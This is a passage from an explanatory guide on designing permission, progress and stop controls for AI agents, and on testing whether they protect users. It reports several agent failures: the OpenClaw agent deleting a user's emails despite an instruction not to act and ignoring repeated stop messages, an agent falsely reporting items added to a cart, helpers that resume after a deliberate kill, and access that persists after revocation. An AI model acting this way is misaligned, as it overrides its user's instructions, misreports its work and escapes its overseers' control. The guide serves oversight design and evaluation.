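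If the software learns from past answers, the user should be able to see and correct what it has learned. *Hedwig* explains why it is checking in and, where relevant, how the question relates to earlier decisions. This explanation matters more for questions the software has stopped asking, because the user has no other way to notice them. A settings page could list each of these questions with an explanation, such as "You shared your travel dates with hotels four times, so the agent no longer asks", and a button to start asking again.

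## Showing progress and giving the user a way to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her mailbox. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps. Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

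According to Willison (2026), who reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots of the chat, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running it. By the time she killed the processes, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, said that Yue lost her entire inbox, but one of the agent's commands referred to a list of emails to keep.

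Yue had used the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox. She thinks her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room, and that her instruction was lost as a result. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. The public evidence comes from her own posts, so the cause is not certain.

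Whatever the cause, nothing enforced her instruction. A read-only token would have blocked the deletions with or without compaction. Afterwards, the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to get approval before acting, but that rule is also an unenforced instruction.

### A stop that works without the agent

OpenClaw had a stop command. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) quotes a reply telling Yue that sending "stop" by itself would have aborted the run, though she might have had to repeat it if several tasks were queued. She had typed the word only as part of longer messages.

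A test release soon afterwards added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases, and accepted punctuation after them, according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three phrases Yue tried. But a stop phrase has to be the whole message. By default, the software passes other messages to the agent as guidance, so whether "stop deleting my email" stops the agent would still depend on the model's response.

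The stop control should be a button, so that a person in a panic doesn't have to guess the right words. The button also has to act on something other than the model. In the trip example, the developer has already put a checker between the agent and the traveller's accounts. Pressing "Stop" can make that checker block every further call from the task, whatever the model writes next.

If the checker runs on a server, the traveller can reach it from any device. If the agent runs on a computer at home, its software can contact the server every few seconds and halt when it gets no reply. A poor connection would sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that is usually better than an agent nobody can reach.

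The harm done before an agent halts is roughly

rate of harm × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the stop to take effect).

Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second, its owner notices after 20 seconds, and the stop command takes two seconds to work. If the owner needs three minutes to reach another computer, the agent deletes 404 emails. If a stop button is three seconds away, it deletes 50, 40 of them before the owner notices. Once the button is close, most of the harm comes from noticing late, which is why the stop control belongs beside the progress view.

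A stop button can't prevent a harmful step that finishes before the user can press it. By the time the traveller sees "Paying €420", the payment has probably gone through, so the approval prompt before step 7 is still necessary. For repeated actions, the developer can also set a limit that works even if nobody is watching, such as 20 deletions before the agent has to ask again.

### What the progress view should show

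Suppose the traveller accepted the plan in its original order, with the cancellation before the new booking. At 22:52, the progress view might contain this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan, with the current step marked | Steps 4 to 6 done. Now on step 7: opening the Hotel Linden's checkout page |
| Departures from the plan | The Linden costs €432 with city tax. The plan allowed €420 |
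| Access in use | The hotel's site in your browser. Permission to send mail is granted but not yet used |
| What has already changed | Three calendar entries moved. Hotel Mercator cancelled at 22:51, no fee |
| Next irreversible step | Pay the Hotel Linden. The agent will ask you first |

A "Stop" button would stay on the screen next to this information, including on a phone. Without the row about access, the traveller couldn't tell that an agent supposedly dealing with a hotel was also reading mail.

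Instead, many products show a log of everything the agent did. *HANSEL* (2026) uses a shopping task to illustrate the problem. An agent may repeat and refine a search many times without making progress, and the log lists every click and scroll even though none of them contributes to the answer. The traveller should be able to open such a log, but the main view should reduce a dozen failed searches to one line.

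The software should also base the progress view on evidence from outside the model. In a study described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent ordering food reported that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. For step 6, the view should therefore show "cancellation requested" until the hotel's site or an email confirms the cancellation, and only then show "cancelled".

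### Pause, stop, take over, revoke and undo

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists "interrupt, pause, or takeover" as a single way to oversee an agent while it works. Users need to know how these three controls differ, because each leaves different things running.

| Control | What it does | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the next action and keeps the plan and the grant | Actions already sent, and deadlines that continue to approach |
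| Stop | Ends the task | Helper agents, background programs and scheduled jobs, unless the software ends them too |
| Take over | Lets the user operate the browser while the agent waits | Helper agents working elsewhere, and a plan that may no longer match the page |
| Revoke access | Makes a service refuse the agent's token | The agent itself, its other tools and any data it has copied |
| Undo | Reverses finished actions | An agent that may do the same thing again |

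In OpenClaw, some work can continue after a stop. OpenClaw instructs users to end a background process by asking the agent to run a kill command, which again depends on the agent. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* explains that helper agents run in their own sessions and have a separate kill command. According to OpenClaw, the main program automatically resumes recently interrupted helpers when it restarts, and can do so even after someone has forcibly killed the program.

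Having an agent resume its work is useful after a power cut, but a person who killed the program on purpose wants it to stay stopped. The software therefore has to record deliberate stops separately from crashes. If every helper and scheduled job must go through the same permission checker under the same grant, one stop can block them all.

On the trip, the agent might have scheduled the Mercator's cancellation for 23:30. A traveller who pauses the agent at 23:00 and goes to bed would want to know whether the cancellation will still run. If it does, the agent acts while apparently paused, and if it doesn't, the traveller owes €80 at midnight. The pause screen should show which will happen and let the traveller change it.

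Taking over is useful when the traveller would rather do a step themselves, such as entering card details. The agent then has to look at the page again before it continues, because the traveller may have chosen another room. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, correct it, and have the agent continue from there. But Zhou and colleagues found that a take-over button didn't indicate when people should check.

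When an agent is doing damage, the safest order is to stop it, revoke its access and then undo what it did. If Yue had started restoring emails while the agent was still running, the agent could have deleted them again. Revoking access is also a backup if the stop fails, because the provider enforces it. Yue could probably have used her phone to revoke the agent's access in her Google account settings, though few people would think of that in the moment. Revoking access inside the agent's own app is less dependable, since Claude Cowork let a reopened session keep its access to a folder.

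### A stop between two hotels

Now suppose the traveller presses "Stop" at 22:52. The agent has cancelled the Hotel Mercator but has not booked the Linden. A message such as "Task stopped" would be accurate, but it could leave the traveller believing that the old booking still exists. The screen should instead say something like this:

- **Stopped at 22:52.** The agent can't take any more actions, and no helper or scheduled job is running.
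- **You have no hotel for either week.** The agent cancelled the Hotel Mercator without a fee. It did not book or pay for the Hotel Linden.
- **Your calendar shows the new dates.** The agent moved three entries.
- **Ana and Jonas don't know yet.** The message is still a draft.

The first line should appear only once the software has confirmed it. If the traveller had pressed "Stop" during the payment, the screen would have to show "We don't yet know whether the hotel charged your card". The software should then check with the hotel before offering to try again, because a second attempt could pay for the room twice.

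The best next step depends on why the traveller stopped the agent. A colleague may have written that the meeting will stay on its old date, or the traveller may simply dislike the Linden. The screen can offer a choice for each situation:

| Choice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Continue with the Linden | The agent checks the price again and asks before paying |
| Find another hotel | The agent goes back to comparing hotels, with no permission to pay |
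| Return to the old dates | The agent moves the calendar entries back and looks for a room at the Mercator, which may now cost more |
| Finish it myself | The screen shows the dates, links to both hotels and the draft message |

None of these should start automatically. An "Undo everything" button would also be misleading, because it could restore the calendar but not the room. The agent would need a new approval to rebook the Mercator, because that is a new booking. It shouldn't restore the calendar by default either, since a traveller who only dislikes the Linden still needs the new dates.

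When a task stops, the software should keep its record but revoke its write access. Otherwise, the old permission to message Ana and Jonas could remain in place for a trip that is no longer happening. If the traveller decides to continue, the software can issue a new grant for the remaining steps.

### Errors that people miss in the record

A progress view helps only if people can spot problems in it, and recent studies suggest that they often can't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each at a large technology company, using the Magentic-UI prototype. In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once and could check the plan, a log of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser.

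Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting recipes in five of ten, and comparing annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that the format also mattered, because a flowchart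 emphasises the process.

In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface based on the list. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The added confidence is still a concern, because someone who feels sure has less reason to press "Stop".

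*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people overseeing an agent's programming work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. A visible failure could make them look more closely, but the effect did not always last.

These participants mostly checked information or code. A traveller checking a hotel booking knows the right city and dates, so they should find a mistake more easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends automating checks that don't require judgement. For the trip, the software could compare the dates, price and recipients with the plan and highlight any differences, so the traveller would only have to judge whether they matter.

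### An old problem in automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are bad at monitoring machines that usually work. Engineers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

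Taking over is also hard. Operators who have not been controlling the process need time to work out its current state, and their skills fade when they rarely use them. They can't check each decision as it happens if the machine decides faster than they can or uses information they lack.

Not all of this applies to the trip, since the traveller won't forget how to book a hotel and the whole errand may take less than half an hour. But most travellers won't watch the agent for even five minutes, because the point of using one is to do something else. The participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, and some found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away. Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also found supervising agents mentally demanding, though most said that agents reduced their workload.

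Bainbridge's argument suggests that a designer shouldn't count on the traveller to watch continuously. The software can stay quiet while the agent follows the plan and alert the traveller when the agent departs from it, gets stuck or reaches an irreversible step. The software should also block the irreversible step until the traveller responds. Alerts can wear people out just as approval prompts do, so a failed hotel search shouldn't trigger one.

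*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) offers some support for relying more on prevention. It cites a comparison of oversight methods for agents that operate computers, in which the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Some evidence from real use is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed.

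| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without manual approval | About 20%, with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5%, with around 10 sessions | About 9% |

A *turn* lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and warns against rules that would force people to approve every action.

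The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that experienced users supervise better. New users can refuse an action at the approval prompt, while experienced users who have turned prompts off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* argues from the same data that people grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

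In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other three of the five most common reasons were that the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Preventing harm was not a separate category, although some corrections probably prevented it.

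People seem to interrupt mainly to steer the agent. Developers should make it easy for users to pause the agent, add an instruction such as "I need a refundable room" and let it continue. If the only control ends the task, people may hesitate to use it for a small correction. There should still be a separate "Stop" button, so that people in a hurry can end the task without explaining anything.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops reduce the user's need to watch, but only when the model detects its own uncertainty, and Yue's agent gave no sign of any.

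Nearly all the Claude Code data comes from software work. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a programmer could often watch one from start to finish. By early January, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes, which is longer than the half-hour that Bainbridge described.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

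High-risk systems include certain AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of regulated products. A personal agent that reschedules a trip would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could be. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and a year later to those in regulated products. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

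The safe-state requirement is useful for the trip even where the law doesn't apply. If the agent stops right after cancelling the Mercator, it has responded to the stop button but left the traveller with nowhere to stay. Booking the Linden first is safer because a stop would at worst leave the traveller with two bookings, and they could cancel the Mercator for free until midnight.

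## Testing whether a permission flow protects people

Most errands would go well without any of the features described so far for the trip, from the read-only start to the stop button, so a team could build them all and still not know whether they protect anyone. To find out, the team has to watch people use the flow while the agent attempts things it shouldn't do, and count how many of those attempts succeed.

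### Approval rates, satisfaction and felt control

Most teams already have other numbers, such as approval rates, but these are poor substitutes. An approval rate depends heavily on what the agent asks. If the team removes most of the harmless prompts, the rate can fall even though users are no better at judging requests.

A team can't assume that satisfied users were protected. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop and dealt with an AI service agent. Their ratings of the agent had little to do with whether it left the company's records in the correct state, though faults in some of the tasks may have weakened the connection.

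Feeling in control is also weak evidence that a permission flow protects people. After the simulated day, Yan asked people to rate their agreement with five statements, including that they felt in control and understood what each decision allowed. None of the ratings differed reliably between the three designs, although people who wrote rules let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions each than people who approved every action. With 34 to 44 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Still, a team that had only the ratings would have had no reason to avoid the weakest design.

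People often can't report their own lapses either. *Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between how attentive people feel, what they visibly do, and whether their checks could reveal a problem. In its interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several people hadn't realised they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as a model citing an article that didn't exist. Counting clicks doesn't solve this, because people can keep responding without checking. One interviewee described long exchanges in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

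### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | Planted unwanted actions that never ran ÷ all planted unwanted actions |
| Required actions completed | Required actions that ran ÷ all required actions |
| Excess access | Access granted ÷ access used in a clean run |
| Plans changed | Plans edited or rejected ÷ all plans shown |
| Plan errors found | Planted errors that people corrected or rejected ÷ all planted errors |
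| Early and late detection | Share of planted requests refused near the start, and near the end |
| Stopping time | Time of the last effect in any connected service − time of pressing "Stop" |
| Access after revocation | Attempts that still succeed ÷ all attempts |

Blocked overreach and completed work should be measured together, since a flow that refuses everything blocks all overreach but completes no work. In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked slightly more overreach than those with the automatic reviewer, but completed 94% of the required actions, compared with 97% for the automatic reviewer group. A team should decide before testing how large a drop in completed work it would accept. Yan had not set such a limit, and so did not claim that the designs were equally good at completing work.

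The team should measure excess access separately for each kind of access, as the ratio of what was granted to what was used. If the trip's grant covers a mailbox of 20,000 messages and the agent needs six, the ratio for data is over 3,000. If the grant lasts 30 days and the task takes 40 minutes, the ratio for time is 1,080. The team should measure use in a run with no mistakes or attacks, because an agent that reads the entire mailbox would otherwise get a perfect score of 1. A low ratio can also mean that people refused access the task needed. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a user study in which people withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that required them.

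A team can learn little from the share of plans that people change unless it knows which plans were wrong. It can plant an error, such as a room booked for the wrong week, in half of the plans and leave the rest sound. It should then count the errors people found and the sound plans they made worse.

To measure fatigue, the team can randomly assign each person to see a planted request as, say, the fifth prompt or the fiftieth. It should separately report how many people left before the fiftieth, because those who remain may be mostly fast clickers, as may have happened in Anthropic's experiment.

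### Running the test

For the trip, a team could proceed like this:

1. Write a script with the required steps and some planted overreach. The agent might add a third recipient to the message, buy €18 of travel insurance, open the traveller's bank transactions "to check the budget" or delete old booking emails. Each prompt must give a careful person enough information to object.
2. Try the planted actions on a few people first. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. If most people welcome an action, letting it through is weak evidence of poor protection. Yan also ended each session by listing the actions that had run and asking whether each was fine, unwanted or uncertain.
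3. Fix the agent's behaviour, so that everyone faces the same requests, and vary the order. If the flow includes an automatic reviewer, record its decisions beforehand for this test and measure its own errors separately.
4. Randomly assign people to the new flow or to a comparison, such as a flow that asks about every action.
5. Before recruiting anyone, write down the main measure, the number of participants and the reasons for excluding a session.
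6. Take the results from the test accounts and not from the agent's report. If a message went to a third person, the mail account will contain it.

### Testing the stop control and revocation

The team can test stopping and revoking hundreds of times because these tests don't need participants. It can have the agent add a numbered entry to a test calendar every second, press "Stop" at random moments, and compare the time of each press with the time the calendar service recorded for the last entry. The clock used to time the presses has to agree with the calendar service's clock. Some runs should include a helper agent, a scheduled job or a lost connection, and the team should report the slowest stop as well as the typical one.

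If none of *n* test runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 5% after 60 runs without a failure and 1% after 300.

To test revocation, a team can copy the procedure that Michael and Roesner used on commercial agents, with a clean environment and a dedicated account. After revoking a permission, the team repeats the tasks that needed it and checks whether the menus show the change. It should also reopen old sessions, because Claude Cowork kept its access in them after revocation.

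Overlapping permissions need their own test. In AC4A, a user may have one permission for October and another that also covers it. Sharma and Grossman warn that removing one doesn't guarantee an end to access, because the other may still allow it. The test is to revoke each permission by itself and try to read the October data again.

Refusals are worth testing too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. A tester could forbid the agent to open the bank's site and then see whether it looks for the same transactions in the bank's emails.

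### How many participants

A result from a few dozen people can be almost useless. If a share *p* of *n* people catch a planted request, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true share:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Anthropic's experiment had 143 catches among 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%. Seven catches among 50 people would give nearly the same rate, 14%, but the interval would be 7% to 26%. A design with a true catch rate of 8% or 25% could produce that result.

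To compare two designs with true detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Detection rates to separate | People per design |
|---|---|
| 14% and 40% | 42 |
| 14% and 25% | 200 |
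| 14% and 20% | 610 |

Detecting a difference between 14% and 25% therefore takes about 400 people in total. At the $10 Yan paid each participant, that costs $4,000 before fees, which most companies can afford. With 50 people per design, the team would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the same difference, and would probably conclude that the new flow made no difference.

These numbers are for one planted request per person. Showing each person several requests reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who approves one bad request is more likely to approve the next. In Yan's study, the 20.1-point gap between rule-writers and people who approved each action comes from 483 decisions by 69 people. The margin of error would have been about 9 points if those decisions had been independent, but it was 12 after Yan accounted for repeated decisions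 by the same person. This suggests, roughly, that seven answers from one person gave less information than four from different people, so about 55 people per design, each shown seven requests, might replace the 200.

### Janus and simulated users

A team can test designs on simulated users before paying hundreds of people to try them. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built *Janus*, a public test bed, for this purpose. It combines an agent whose permission system researchers can swap with software that runs the evaluations automatically. The designs vary in how they involve the user. One of them, according to Yan, turns a single decision into a broader rule.

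Brigham and colleagues tested six designs in three scenarios with three *synthetic responders*, programs that answer in the user's place. If they tested every design in every scenario with every responder, they covered 54 combinations. With 200 people for each combination, the same comparison would take 10,800 participants.

Brigham and colleagues found that user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security. A model can't always replace that input. In one of the paper's examples, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the user may know whether the sender is a relative. The researchers also found that AI help with decisions can reduce the user's mental load and that designers have to allow for fatigue. No design was best everywhere; for instance, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

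The last finding is the most useful to a team because it is a reason to test a flow on the team's own kind of task. Janus can also expose a design that fails even when the user answers perfectly. But it can't show how many travellers would notice a third recipient at 22:50, because a synthetic responder tires only as fast as its designers decide.

Language models that play users are also too agreeable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 of them with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The study used customer service conversations, not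 permission prompts, but a simulator that rarely objects to mistakes seems poorly suited to testing whether people object when an agent overreaches.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, which is nearly as large as the gap between 14% and 25%. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes keeping simulated users but making their calibration part of the test. For a permission flow, a team could run several simulators, check them against a small group of people, and drop any conclusion that changes with the simulator.

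### Planting dangerous requests

A planted request must not be able to do harm. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, and Yan's assistant had no real accounts. Consent is harder, because participants who know that some requests are traps will look for them. On the consent screen, Yan told participants that the study was about collaboration with an AI assistant, what it would record, and that they could stop at any time. That seems a fair compromise if the team also explains the planted requests afterwards and lets people withdraw their data. Yan had no access to an ethics board, but a company can at least ask someone outside the project to review the plan. If the participants are employees, their managers shouldn't see individual results.

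Planting test requests in customers' real sessions would give the most realistic numbers, but the customers haven't agreed to it. It could also teach them that an alarming prompt is probably a test, and so make them take real ones less seriously.

An artificial test can overstate or understate how well people detect overreach. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, far more than a traveller should meet in real life, and people who see several odd requests may become more careful. But they also have nothing of their own to lose, which may make them less careful. A team can give them a small stake, such as a €10 fee plus a €6 bonus that shrinks by €2 with each unwanted purchase. Even then, I would trust the difference between two designs more than either design's detection rate, since both groups face the same artificial conditions.

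### Specialists and the general public

A team building a flow for booking trips needs to test it with people who don't build software, like the participants in Yan's study, who saw a tool's technical name only if they asked for it. The public is also more varied than a team's colleagues. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a team that serves these groups has to recruit testers from them.

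Tests with specialists need planted defects that are harder to spot. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, so a planted defect should pass the tests too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each participant received correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the checks, and code that visibly failed. Comparing each person's responses across the three cases requires fewer participants, which helps when they are experienced programmers. The order has to vary, because a visible failure can make someone more careful in the next task. Where possible, the developers should work on a copy of a project they know, since someone working in unfamiliar code may miss a dangerous command only because they don't know what the folder contains.
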